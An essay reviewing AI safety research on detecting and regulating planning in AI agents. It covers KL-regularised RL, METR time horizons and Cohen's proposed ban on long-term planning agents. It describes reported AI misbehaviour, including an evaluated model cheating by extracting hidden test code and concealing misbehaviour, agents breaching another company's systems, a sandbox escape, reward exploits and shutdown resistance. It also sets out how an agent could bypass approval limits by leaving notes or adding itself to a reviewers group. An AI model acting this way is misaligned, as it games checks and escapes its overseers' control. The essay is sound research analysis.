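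Nobody can train a language model to stay close to human behavior directly, only to a model that imitates it. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this matters. Suppose people never delete a company's only backup, but an imitator does so 1% of the time because it hasn't seen enough data to rule it out. KL divergence, the usual measure of distance, depends on direction. Measured from the people to the imitator, it is only 0.01 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it. But measured from the agent to the people, the divergence is infinite, because the agent sometimes does what they never do.

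The problem gets worse when an agent looks for such openings. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of human behaviour and gives shorter explanations more weight. One explanation is that people behave normally until some event that has never happened before, and then do whatever earns the most reward. Every past observation fits this explanation as well as it fits the explanation that people always behave normally. The imitator can't rule it out, so an agent can switch to maximising reward after the event at a limited KL cost. In bits, the cost is at most about

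$$K(U)+K(E)+K(s)+d$$

Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that describes something, $U$ is the agent's utility function, $E$ is the event, $s$ is a number that sets how well the agent must do, and $d$ is a constant for the remaining code.

The switch adds to the total only once. If it adds 100 bits, or 69 nats, and the agent takes a million actions, that averages only 0.00007 nats per action. A limit on the average could therefore look very strict and still allow the switch.

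Safer demonstrators don't help, because the bound doesn't depend on how they behaved. More data helps very little. It can make simple events less surprising, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Quantilizers have the same weakness if their base distribution comes from an imitator, because the bound is then ten times the expected cost of the imitator rather than of the people it imitates.

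#### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for a milder version of this effect in Mixtral, an open language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a conversation while Mixtral wrote the student's replies. The agent earned more reward when a separate model rated the student's replies as more positive. Its total KL budget was 10 or 20 nats for a 256-token conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half a point, so the agent could collect many half-points in one conversation. It switched from double to single spacing to fit more in. It used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which Mixtral predicted that the silence would continue. With 10 nats, the agent was silent less consistently. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, preferred Mixtral's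 own teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 84.7%.

A budget of 10 nats allows the agent to always do something that the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that real teachers respond to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with repeated silence even that often. If they are right, the agent's behavior was further from that of real people than from that of the base model, which imitates them.

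The experiment included only seven training runs, and the researchers discarded one because its agent earned much less reward. Staying silent is also neither dangerous nor a long-range plan. The results show that a small budget can allow an agent to behave in simple ways that people wouldn't, but not that a capable agent would use the budget to escape control.

#### An imitator that asks for help

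Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious base model. It considers several plausible models of a person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose two models disagree about an administrator's next step:

| Next step | First model | Second model | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the records | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Check disk space | 30% | 35% | 30% |
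| Delete the originals | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Ask for help | – | – | 10% |

As long as one of the models is right about the person, the imitator is never more likely than the person to take any given action. An agent that stays close to the imitator therefore stays at least as close to the person, and can't take an action the person would never take.

The method needs people available to help, although requests for help should become rarer over time. The researchers expect it to perform somewhat above human level but not as well as possible. They couldn't test it because the exact version requires too much computation to run and they have no practical approximation.

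### Turning agency down while the model runs

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose controls for three properties of a working agent:

- *Preference rigidity* is how consistently the agent keeps its preferences from one task to the next, whatever the task requires.
- *Independent operation* is how far it can proceed without asking a person.
- *Goal persistence* is how long it keeps pursuing a goal and trying new strategies when it meets obstacles.

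Each "agency slider" would use two probes. One would score a property, such as independence, from the model's activations. The other would supply a steering direction, and a controller would adjust the steering strength until the score reached a target between −1 and 1. For example, an agent in a power station could be set to low independence but high persistence, so that it asked before acting and didn't give up on essential tasks.

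Boddy and Joseph have not tested the sliders. They base the idea on a 2024 study that used probes to read and change a chatbot's internal representation of its user's age, gender, education and social status. A user's age is one fact, but goal persistence may involve many mechanisms that differ between tasks, as latent planning seems to. Researchers have steered a Sokoban network's route and the last word of a language model's couplet, but we can't infer from this whether one direction would control how persistently an agent works on a month-long project.

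Moving a slider could also leave the agent's behaviour unchanged, much as changing the next-box probe's output had almost no effect on the Sokoban network. Boddy and Joseph plan to choose layers by their effect on behaviour, which should help. But their argument that sliders would resist deception depends on the probes measuring what causes the agent's behaviour.

Lowering persistence might also make the agent worse at its job. An agent that stops trying to get around the manager might give up after the first network error. To test for this, researchers could give an agent some tasks with an ordinary fault and others with a rule that it mustn't bypass. A useful slider would reduce attempts to bypass the rule without reducing success on the tasks with faults.

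### Simpler limits

Developers can also restrict the software around the model, which doesn't require them to find a goal in its activations.

| Limit | How a long plan could survive it | What the database job would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in one run | The agent leaves notes for its next run | Time spent on restarts |
| Tokens of written reasoning | The model reasons in its activations or over several runs | Careful ordering of the steps |
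| Memory between runs | The agent leaves traces in files or other systems | The record of what it has copied |
| Permissions | The agent finds a security flaw or persuades a person to act | Speed, when a step needs approval |

Suppose the database has 60 tables, and the agent can copy one per step but must stop after 20 steps. At the end of its first run it writes, "Tables 1 to 20 done. Start at 21." The next run reads the note and continues, so three runs complete a 60-step plan. A run can also act on an earlier run's predictions. If the agent also writes, "Keep the old administrator account, we'll need it on Friday", the next run may keep the account without working out why.

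Deleting all notes would stop the hidden plan but also the migration. The developer could instead let the agent save only the number of the last table it copied. A number from 1 to 60 holds less than six bits, which leaves little room for a plan. But the agent could still leave traces elsewhere. If its first run creates a group called "migration reviewers" and adds itself, a later run with no memory of the first can find the group and use it to approve a deletion. Resetting each agent's own memory also wouldn't have erased the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July.

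Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to start afresh with every question, so that it can't accumulate information about its situation. They note that a hidden agent might still infer its situation from the wording of a question, so they suggest leaving out any mention of the AI or telling it to assume that its answer will have no effect. Developers could do this for a question about chemistry, but an agent that works in a company's database needs a lot of information about its environment.

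A limit on written reasoning may prevent some complicated plans, but it also gives monitors less to read.

Permissions restrict what an agent can do whether or not it plans. But access that seems limited may still allow a great deal. Bengio and colleagues point out that the leader of an organisation could do all their work remotely, so confining an agent to the internet isn't much of a restriction. Software that enforces permissions can also have flaws. A half-hour limit on each run might have stopped the OpenAI model that spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, unless it had saved what it had learned for the next run.

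For the migration, the company could give the agent an account that can read and copy records but can't delete them or change who approves deletions. The manager would approve the deletion in a separate system that the agent can't reach. This would block the four-step plan to bypass the manager, and the company would lose little time because the manager had to approve the deletion anyway. Someone still has to notice beforehand that it's dangerous to let the agent both create groups and edit the approval rule, even if each permission seems harmless.

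## How can emerging planning be told from greater competence?

Suppose the company that moved its records then upgrades its database agent. The new version completes more migrations than the old one, but it also bypasses the manager's approval more often. It may have started to plan for results that the old version ignored. Or it may have the same inclinations and be better at whatever it tries, including finding weaknesses in an approval rule.

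Researchers still disagree about whether planning mainly develops separately from skill or mainly consists of the same habits that make an agent good at its job. If it is separate, developers might be able to detect it early and limit it while the agent keeps improving, but if it consists of those habits, any limit on it will reduce the agent's performance somewhat.

### What should happen as models improve?

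Arbital's *Big-picture strategic awareness*, a wiki page attributed to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, places the change at the point where a planner understands its own situation. It would have to know that it is an AI running on a computer, that its programmers have their own beliefs and goals, and that the complicated world around it matters for its goals. It can then work out that it will stop acting if someone shuts the computer down. The page predicts that it will, by default, reason about how to prevent a shutdown and how to keep its programmers from wanting one. Several kinds of dangerous behaviour should therefore appear at about the same time, caused by self-knowledge rather than any new skill at tasks.

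According to the page, machine-learning systems were nowhere near this point when it was written. Today's models have much of the knowledge it describes. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and observed substantial situational awareness and reasoning about the test environment. The model also cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but METR reported no systematic power-seeking. This combination counts against the simplest version of Arbital's view. A defender could answer that the argument applies only to consequentialist agents, which Sol may not be, or that a shrewd agent wouldn't reveal itself in a test. Either could be true, but anyone who relies on either should say beforehand what behaviour, in what kind of model, would change their mind.

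#### Habits that add up to planning

In *Context-dependent consequentialism*, an unfinished dialogue between Gillen and mattmacdermott, mattmacdermott expects models to plan in some contexts but not others. A model might choose chess moves by searching ahead but choose jokes by repeating ones it has seen, without considering their effect. A model can also know things that it doesn't use when planning. Suppose a model can carry out a six-month machine-learning project but runs short of computing power. It may know how someone could break into a server and take over its graphics processors, but never consider doing so, because training taught it to combine the tactics that human researchers use.

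Gillen thinks that gap would close. He describes a spectrum of programs, from those that replay a memorised plan to those that work out every action from the desired result, and he argues that research needs something near the planning end. A researcher constantly notices that something is missing, looks for a way to get it, and backtracks when an attempt fails. A model that had learned this pattern in thousands of settings would have to make a strange exception to avoid using it to get GPUs. He claims he could find more than ten parts of any truly novel project that differ more from the training data than the search for GPUs does.

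Gillen's partner could not refute that claim, but later replied that what a model can retrieve depends on the context. Some language models can name Tom Cruise's mother but can't name her son when given her name. A general habit of looking for useful knowledge might have similar gaps. Gillen accepts that knowledge can be hard to retrieve but expects the attempt to retrieve it to be general.

The attack on Hugging Face looks a lot like Gillen's example. Agents trying to find out how a scorer worked looked for credentials and broke into another company's systems. This is evidence that capable agents will extend their search to forbidden means when they meet an obstacle. It is weaker evidence about how they search, because we don't know how close these steps were to what the agents had practised in training.

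Another of mattmacdermott's examples applies to the upgraded database agent. In it, two chess programs use the same kind of tree search, but one judges positions with a few crude rules and the other with excellent learned estimates. The program with better estimates behaves much more like something that wants to win, although its search is no more consequentialist. Gillen objected that this way of talking mixes up competence and coherence. The objection is fair, and the measures based on predicting behaviour also mix up the two.

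Gradual and distinct emergence could also be stages of one process. *ricraz's shortform* describes a spectrum from "heuristic" to "agent", along which ordinary habits of concern for other people can combine into something that pursues consequentialist goals. Training might then produce a planner without our seeing a sharp boundary.

#### A different goal for every prompt

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* accepts that developers are training flexible systems with goals, but doubts that these systems will have the kind of goal people fear. Its example is a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever when it hears a note. If someone puts the rat six steps away, it will probably walk six steps, so we predict its behavior better by assuming that it is heading for the lever than by assuming that it always takes three steps.

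A model that makes sure someone gets to a meeting next Thursday is flexible in a similar way, and its goal even extends past the end of the training episode. In the next episode, it may work just as hard on a scientific question. The stories of AI takeover that the essay examines need a goal that stays the same from one prompt to the next. Write $e$ for an episode and $o$ for an outcome, and the difference is in the order of two symbols:

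$$\forall e\ \exists o:\ \text{the model pursues } o \text{ in } e\qquad\qquad \exists o\ \forall e:\ \text{the model pursues } o \text{ in } e$$

Success at many different jobs supports the claim that a model pursues some outcome in every episode. The essay finds no good argument from that claim to the further one that the model pursues the same outcome in all of them.

The argument does have that gap, but a goal that comes from a prompt can still last. A commenter under the essay imagines an instance that gets a harmful goal from a typo in its instructions. If it can hack into other computers, it can start copies of itself with the same instructions, and every copy will have the same goal.

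The views lead to different expectations about the same agent:

| | Staff can shut the agent down | The agent runs short of computing power | The agent moves to an unrelated job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbital | It looks for ways to prevent this once it understands its situation | It looks for more, for whatever final goal it has | It keeps that final goal |
| Learned habits (mattmacdermott) | It resists if training built a habit that applies here | It tries tactics like those it learned, and may never think of the server | It may plan in one job and not in the other |
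| *Two Tales of AI Takeover* | It resists, if at all, for the sake of its present task | It works round the shortage within the standards it learned | It drops the old goal and takes up the new one |

Developers could test Arbital's prediction without changing the model's skill. They could tell the model about its situation in only some runs, and schedule some shutdowns for after it has finished its task. If the model still resisted shutdown then, a goal that came from the prompt would be a hard way to explain it.

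### METR's task time horizon

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is METR's *task time horizon*. It sounds like a planning horizon but measures something else. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how to calculate it:

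1. Skilled contractors attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to use estimates instead.
2. The model attempts each task in six independent runs.
3. METR fits an S-shaped curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time $t$.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

We can write a curve of this kind as

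$$P(\text{success}\mid t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With $h=4$ hours and $\beta=1$, the model has a 50% chance at four-hour tasks and an 80% chance at one-hour tasks, because $1/(1+\tfrac14)=0.8$.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it completed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

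The 2025 paper estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. One of its main authors, in a January 2026 note for METR (2026), quotes an estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks give unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

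*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an update published on 20 November. It adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. When models had to design new AI evaluations, for example, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

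The trend is more certain than any one model's horizon. METR (2026) found in March that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28–47%.

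#### Why a long task needn't take a long plan

The calculation uses only whether the model succeeded. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. A model might do this one fix at a time, without planning further ahead.

The hours in a time horizon also refer to how long the tasks take people. AI agents usually finish several times faster, partly because they can often write a program in one go where a person would write and revise it. So a four-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for four hours, let alone that it plans four hours ahead.

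Horizons can also differ for reasons unrelated to planning. The January note reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software, because of problems such as poor perception.

Still, some long tasks probably require early preparation for later steps, as when the database agent reserves disk space before it copies anything. A rising horizon is therefore weak evidence of more planning. The evidence would be stronger if, among tasks of equal length, the newer model improved more on those where early choices restrict what is possible later.

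### One model with three time horizons

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 showed how much a measure of competence can depend on what a model is inclined to do. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one case, Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to learn about the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

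The estimate of Sol's horizon then depended on what METR did with these runs:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. As of March, no task in its suite was longer than 30 hours, so the two larger figures are extrapolated far beyond any task the model attempted.

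A run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. Imagine two models that can each solve 80% of tasks honestly. The first never cheats and scores 80%. The second cheats on half the tasks, chosen at random, and solves 80% of the rest honestly. Its score is 40% if we count cheating as failure and 90% if we count successful cheating as success. Leaving out the cheating runs gives the right answer, 80%, but only because the cheating was random. Real models may cheat most on the tasks they find hardest. When METR left out Sol's cheating attempts, it had no data for several informative long tasks.

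The standard method can even lower a model's score because the model plans. An exploit in an intermediate submission helps only later, through what it reveals about the hidden tests. Using one looks like pursuing an instrumental subgoal, though it could also be a trick that training reinforced. METR scores the run as a failure in either case, so a new model that did this more often but was otherwise the same as the old one would appear less competent.

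METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of the task can affect the cheating rate. METR used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI supplied those scores and had to approve the post, although METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

A lower cheating rate in a later model would also be hard to interpret, because a count of detected cheating doesn't show whether the model is less inclined to cheat or better at hiding it. METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer bad tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection.

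### Do larger models become more coherent?

If larger models are becoming agents with stable goals, their choices should fit together better. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) report more consistent preferences in larger models. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) studies coherence by splitting a model's mistakes into a systematic part and a random part. A model that pursues the wrong goal should tend to err in the same direction each time, while a muddled model's mistakes would vary.

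Textbook versions of these two ideas show how they are related. For preferences, take any three outcomes. Someone with a stable ranking never prefers A to B, B to C, and also C to A. Suppose a model follows its ranking on each pair with probability $p$, independently of the other pairs. The chance that its three choices form a circle is

$$p^2(1-p)+p(1-p)^2=p(1-p)$$

That gives 25% for a model that picks at random and 9% for one that follows its ranking 90% of the time.

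For mistakes, let $y$ be the model's numerical answer and $y^*$ the right one. Its average squared error over many attempts is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-y^*)^2\right]=\left(\mathbb{E}[y]-y^*\right)^2+\mathrm{Var}(y)$$

The first term is the systematic part, called *bias*, and the second is the random part, called *variance*. Suppose a migration needs 100 gigabytes of disk space, and we ask a small and a large model many times how much to reserve:

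| | Average answer | Standard deviation | Systematic part | Random part | Random share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 80 | 20 | 400 | 400 | 50% |
| Large model | 98 | 6 | 4 | 36 | 90% |

The large model has less systematic error and less random error, so its answers vary less. But nearly all of the systematic error is gone and only most of the random error, so randomness makes up a larger share of what remains. The same model could also have more consistent preferences, so errors can become proportionally more random while preferences become more consistent.

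Researchers would have to compare a model's stated preferences and its actions in the same situations to find a real conflict between them. If the model's answers consistently favoured one outcome, but its actions promoted that outcome in some runs and worked against it in others, the answers would be a poor guide to what it pursues.

Coherence also differs from planning. The memoriser in our maze is consistent but never looks ahead. When someone blocks its corridor, it makes the same mistake every time, although it has no goal. A searcher whose map contains random errors would make scattered mistakes even though it was planning.

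Larger models are also more capable, which could by itself explain why their preferences are more consistent. A large model may understand a question better and so give the same answer however it is worded. To check this, researchers could compare the large and small models only on questions that both explain correctly in their own words. If the large model is still more consistent, better comprehension becomes a less likely explanation.

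### Does reinforcement learning add planning or skill?

Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because it can increase both success and instrumental behaviour in the same run. It has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check answers automatically but a model can also earn reward by exploiting the checker. We therefore can't tell whether success or instrumental behaviour changed just by comparing a model before and after such training.

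The MONA experiments by Farquhar and colleagues come closer to a controlled comparison and included checks on competence. The model that learned to write trivial tests under ordinary reinforcement learning did badly on the held-back tests, so better programming can't explain its higher reward. Changing the applicants' nationalities in the loan experiment had a similar purpose, since a model that had only become better at judging income and expenses would have kept its score.

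These controls rule out greater skill at the intended task as the explanation. They don't show that the model predicted the later reward when it wrote a trivial test, since training could have reinforced writing such tests as a habit. The experiments also didn't measure more general instrumental behaviour, such as collecting resources or avoiding shutdown.

A study of such behaviour would need a control for the model's ability to carry it out. Suppose researchers count how often a database agent obtains an administrator's password without permission. They also run a version of the job in which the manager tells the agent to get the password, to see how often it can. If unasked attempts succeed as often as requested ones,

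$$\text{rate of unasked attempts}=\frac{\text{unasked successes}}{\text{success rate when asked}}$$

Here are some invented results for one agent before training and two possible results afterwards:

| | Gets it unasked | Gets it when asked | Estimated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 20% | 25% |
| After training, case 1 | 12% | 48% | 25% |
| After training, case 2 | 12% | 24% | 50% |

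In both cases, unasked successes have more than doubled. In the first, the agent tries no more often than before but has become better at getting passwords. In the second, it has become twice as likely to try. The capability-conditioned measure of goal-directedness uses the same kind of correction for goals given in the instructions, and a model that holds back when asked would distort that estimate too. A model might also start trying only because it has learned that it can succeed, so even a real rise in attempts might come from greater competence.

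### Tests that could separate the two

The researchers' best chance is to keep difficulty fixed and change something that matters only to a system that predicts results. They could run four tests of this kind on the old and new versions of the database agent.

#### New obstacles

Gillen calls planning robust if it still works when the agent faces completely new obstacles. He points out that a tester must try a wide range of obstacles and know the agent's history to be sure it isn't repeating something from training. A more competent model has more habits, so an obstacle that was new to the old version may be familiar to the new one.

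One control pairs each new obstacle with a familiar one that people find equally hard. Suppose the old agent gets past 60% of the familiar obstacles and 20% of the new ones. If the new agent manages 90% and 50%, the gap hasn't changed, and general improvement is enough to explain the result. If it manages 90% and 85%, the gap has almost closed, which would suggest that the agent now works out what to do in cases its habits don't cover. A persistent large gap would support mattmacdermott's picture, at least for this kind of job. Better general habits could also close the gap, so a positive result would still need support from the other tests.

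#### Useless subgoals

The experiment in which GPT-OSS-20B kept picking up a useless key shows how to test whether a model takes a useful step because of what that step achieves. For the database agent, testers could leave an administrator's password within reach in two equally difficult versions of a job, only one of which requires the password.

An agent that takes the password only when it needs it is either choosing actions by their results or following a very well-tuned habit. If the new version takes the password when it doesn't need it as often as the old version did, but completes more jobs, the upgrade has mainly improved its skill.

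An agent that takes the password in both versions is harder to interpret. It may have learned that passwords are usually worth having, or it may be taking this one for a goal outside the job. Testers could vary whether the password expires with the job or works for another year, which shouldn't affect a simple habit but might affect a longer plan. If the agent takes neither kind of password, that is mildly reassuring, but less so for a model like Sol that reasons about the test environment and may have inferred that the password is a trap.

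#### Changed payoffs

The experimenters who made sugar pellets sickening to rats changed the value of a result without making the lever any harder to press. With a language model, testers can change a payoff by telling it something new. For instance, the agent can choose between two checks that take equal effort. One prepares the records for an audit on Friday, and the other prepares them for a public release. In half the runs, the instructions say that the company has cancelled the audit. The measure is the change in the agent's choice:

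$$\Delta=P(\text{audit check}\mid\text{audit goes ahead})-P(\text{audit check}\mid\text{audit cancelled})$$

Both checks are equally hard, so a more skilful agent has no reason to prefer either one. A $\Delta$ near 1 means the agent's choice depends on the later result, and a $\Delta$ near 0 means it doesn't. The agent could also score low because it missed or forgot whether the audit is going ahead, so the testers have to ask it afterwards before they attribute a low value to habit.

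The testers could then repeat the test with the payoff two, ten and fifty steps after the choice. The delay at which $\Delta$ drops to zero estimates the planning horizon, which METR's measure doesn't provide. If both agents remember the instructions equally well, but the old one responds only to payoffs up to ten steps away and the new one responds to payoffs fifty steps away, the planning horizon has grown. If the curves of $\Delta$ against delay are the same and the new agent just completes more jobs, the improvement is in competence. The result would still apply only to goals that the testers can vary, which excludes hidden goals.

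#### Removing an internal plan

If researchers can find a plan inside a model, they can remove it and see which abilities the model loses. They need two sets of tasks that the intact model completes equally often, one that requires preparing for a later step and one that doesn't. They also need a control in which they remove something else of the same size.

Suppose the intact agent completes 80% of the tasks that need preparation and 80% of those that don't. With the plan removed, it completes 40% of the first set and 76% of the second. Its success rate has fallen by 40 percentage points on the first set and 4 on the second, a difference of 36 points. If the control removal causes no such difference, the agent was using that plan to look ahead, and its other skills mostly don't depend on it. If the same experiment on the old version shows almost no difference between the two drops, and the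 researchers searched both versions equally carefully for plans, then the new version has come to rely on a plan that the old one didn't use.

If performance drops equally on both sets, the researchers have removed something the agent needs for everything it does and have learned little about planning. If it drops on neither, the agent may not use the plan, or may have a second copy elsewhere. A method developed for puzzles or rhymes may also miss the plans that matter in a database job, so an unsuccessful search can't show that an agent has no plan.

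## Where should a threshold lie, and what should it measure?

A *threshold* is a stated level of a measured property at which a developer or regulator requires safeguards, a pause or a ban. Planning is hard to set a threshold for. The company with the upgraded database agent could run every test described above and still not know whether the agent looks further ahead or just works better, but it has to decide whether to keep using it. The strictest proposal in this field would require that decision before anyone builds the agent.

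### A ban on long-term planning agents

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody can safely test some AI systems, which they call long-term planning agents, and that governments should therefore forbid developers to build them. Jakub Kraus read out their definition in a podcast interview with Cohen. It covers any algorithm designed to produce plans and to favor those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time horizon. Cohen told Kraus that the central example in current research is a reinforcement learning agent with a long horizon.

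An agent trained to maximise a reward that its developers can withhold could give itself the maximum by taking control of whatever delivers the reward. It would then have a reason to stop anyone from interfering. Cohen's version of this argument assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about the world at least as well as people do, and gathers information when doing so is worthwhile. It also assumes that the agent can't rule out in advance that tampering with its reward signal would benefit it, that it can experiment with the signal at little loss, and that a takeover is possible. Cohen says that the argument applies to one category of agents and isn't a prediction about which agents people will build.

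The rest of the argument is about testing. Testers could find out whether an agent would escape by giving it a real chance to, but then it might escape. They could give it a fake chance instead, but a capable agent might recognise the fake and behave well until its developers deploy it.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. A clean test record multiplies the odds that an agent is safe by

$$\frac{P(\text{clean record}\mid\text{safe})}{P(\text{clean record}\mid\text{unsafe})}$$

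Suppose a safe agent never misbehaves, and an unsafe one misbehaves in one test out of 1,000 and can't recognise tests. The chance that the unsafe agent passes 3,000 tests is $0.999^{3000}$, or about 5%, so a clean record makes the odds of safety about 20 times higher. But if the unsafe agent recognises every test, it always passes, and a clean record of any length leaves the odds unchanged. Cohen expects researchers to collect years of good results from agents that can't recognise tests, and thinks those results will be irrelevant to agents that can.

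Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting and controls on production.

#### How would a regulator recognise one?

Cohen would write the definition into law, along with a list of dangerous capabilities and estimates of the resources and kind of training that could produce them. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) quotes the rule from the *Science* article, which counts a system as "dangerously capable" if its developers trained it with enough resources that it might have those capabilities. Cohen suggests measuring resources by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. He calls this measure crude and leaves the threshold open, somewhere between 10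 to the "20 something" and 10 to the "30 something" operations.

Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people, because he expects their actions to remain about as capable as a person's however well they imitate. In 2024, he described chatbots as technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones whose abilities came from imitating human text. The exemption has become harder to apply since then, because reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics. Imitation also does not rule out planning, as the couplet experiments showed. A regulator would also have to decide how to treat a harmless predictor connected to a short program that acts on its predictions, since neither part is a planning agent by itself.

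The words "designed to" are another difficulty. Training can produce a planner that nobody intended, so its developer could honestly say they had designed only a database assistant. The definition might also include too much, because it doesn't specify how long a "long" horizon is. An agent that reserves disk space on Monday for a job on Friday chooses its plan for a later result, so it could count.

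Cohen accepts that a ban would stop some harmless systems. He thinks some long-term planning agents would be "magnificent", but says nobody knows how to make one that could escape human control but wouldn't. He would relax the rules once researchers could verify that an agent wouldn't escape. Meanwhile, he sees room for agents with a short horizon. In one of his designs, an agent works with a person in a sealed room and is designed to maximize only the reward it gets before the door opens. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode, so the agent has no incentive to influence anything outside. Cohen admits such an agent would be inconvenient for many uses.

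#### Does the failure of testing justify a ban?

The argument applies only to agents above a certain level of capability. This is one reply to a critic who complains that no test result could count against it, because an agent that misbehaves under test is dangerous and one that behaves well may be hiding something. Below that level, tests do find problems. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tasks, and the attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation. These cases are compatible with the argument, but they show that present agents often fail to hide their misbehaviour, so tests still provide useful information.

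The argument is therefore a strong reason not to clear an agent that can recognise tests just because it has passed them. It is a weaker reason to ban every system that fits the definition, because it doesn't show where testing stops working. It also doesn't rule out replacing behavioural tests with evidence from inside a network, although researchers don't yet have a detector for dangerous plans.

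### Four things to measure

Other proposals would set the threshold on different quantities. These quantities differ in how early a regulator could know them and in whether they rise when a model merely gets better at its work.

| Quantity | When a regulator could know it | Does it rise with skill alone? | How a planner could stay below the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Skill usually rises with it | It does more reasoning after training |
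| Autonomous actions in a row | Before deployment | No, a skilled agent may need fewer | It takes fewer or larger steps |
| Agency score | After training | Nobody has tested this | It plans in a way the probes miss |
| Stealth and situational awareness | After training | Yes | It underperforms in tests |

#### Training compute

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which brings duties such as providing technical documentation. This is a trigger for safeguards and not a ban. A common estimate of a language model's training compute is $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens in the training data. For Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's open model with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

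$$6\times(4.05\times10^{11})\times(1.5\times10^{13})\approx3.6\times10^{25}$$

so the model is above the European threshold. The great advantage of this measure is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. No model can hide its training compute by behaving well.

But training compute is a poor measure of planning. In the star-graph experiments, small models trained on a suitable mix of problems searched much deeper than the far larger GPT-4o did after training on problems of a single depth. Osogami objects that the compute thresholds are arbitrary and that agents get much of their reasoning ability from the computation they use after training to search through possible answers.

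Regulators could count that later computation too, but Osogami doubts that this would work. Researchers know less about how ability grows with it, and an agent can store the results of one run for use in another, or learn from a long search and then get the same result with little computation. A limit on each run would also not account for the combined risk when many people run copies of the same agent without knowing about one another. If each copy has a 1% chance of finding a dangerous loophole, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 100 copies finds it is $1-0.99^{100}$, or 63%.

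#### The number of actions in a row

Osogami proposes limiting how many actions an agent may take before a person steps in. The designers first exclude any action that is dangerous in itself, such as launching a weapon. They then raise the limit one action at a time, letting agents take up to $T$ actions by themselves if there is enough evidence that all sequences of $T-1$ actions carry very low risk. The count could include only actions that affect the outside world, such as commands to other software, and not the tokens a model writes while reasoning.

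Before deployment, the regulator would review a developer's list of permitted actions, its proposed limit and its evidence that shorter sequences of actions are safe. Different kinds of agent would have different limits. An agent could count its own actions and shut down when it reached its limit. For agents that work together, Osogami would count the actions in a graph that shows how each agent's actions depend on the others'. He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance.

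The proposal has a practical advantage over measures that depend on the state of the world, because an agent's actions are easier to record than everything they might affect. But going from $T-1$ to $T$ isn't always a small change. The agent described earlier created a group of reviewers, added itself, changed the approval rule and then approved its own request to delete data. The first three steps deleted nothing, so a company could have thousands of harmless three-step runs on record and still lose its data when it allowed a fourth step.

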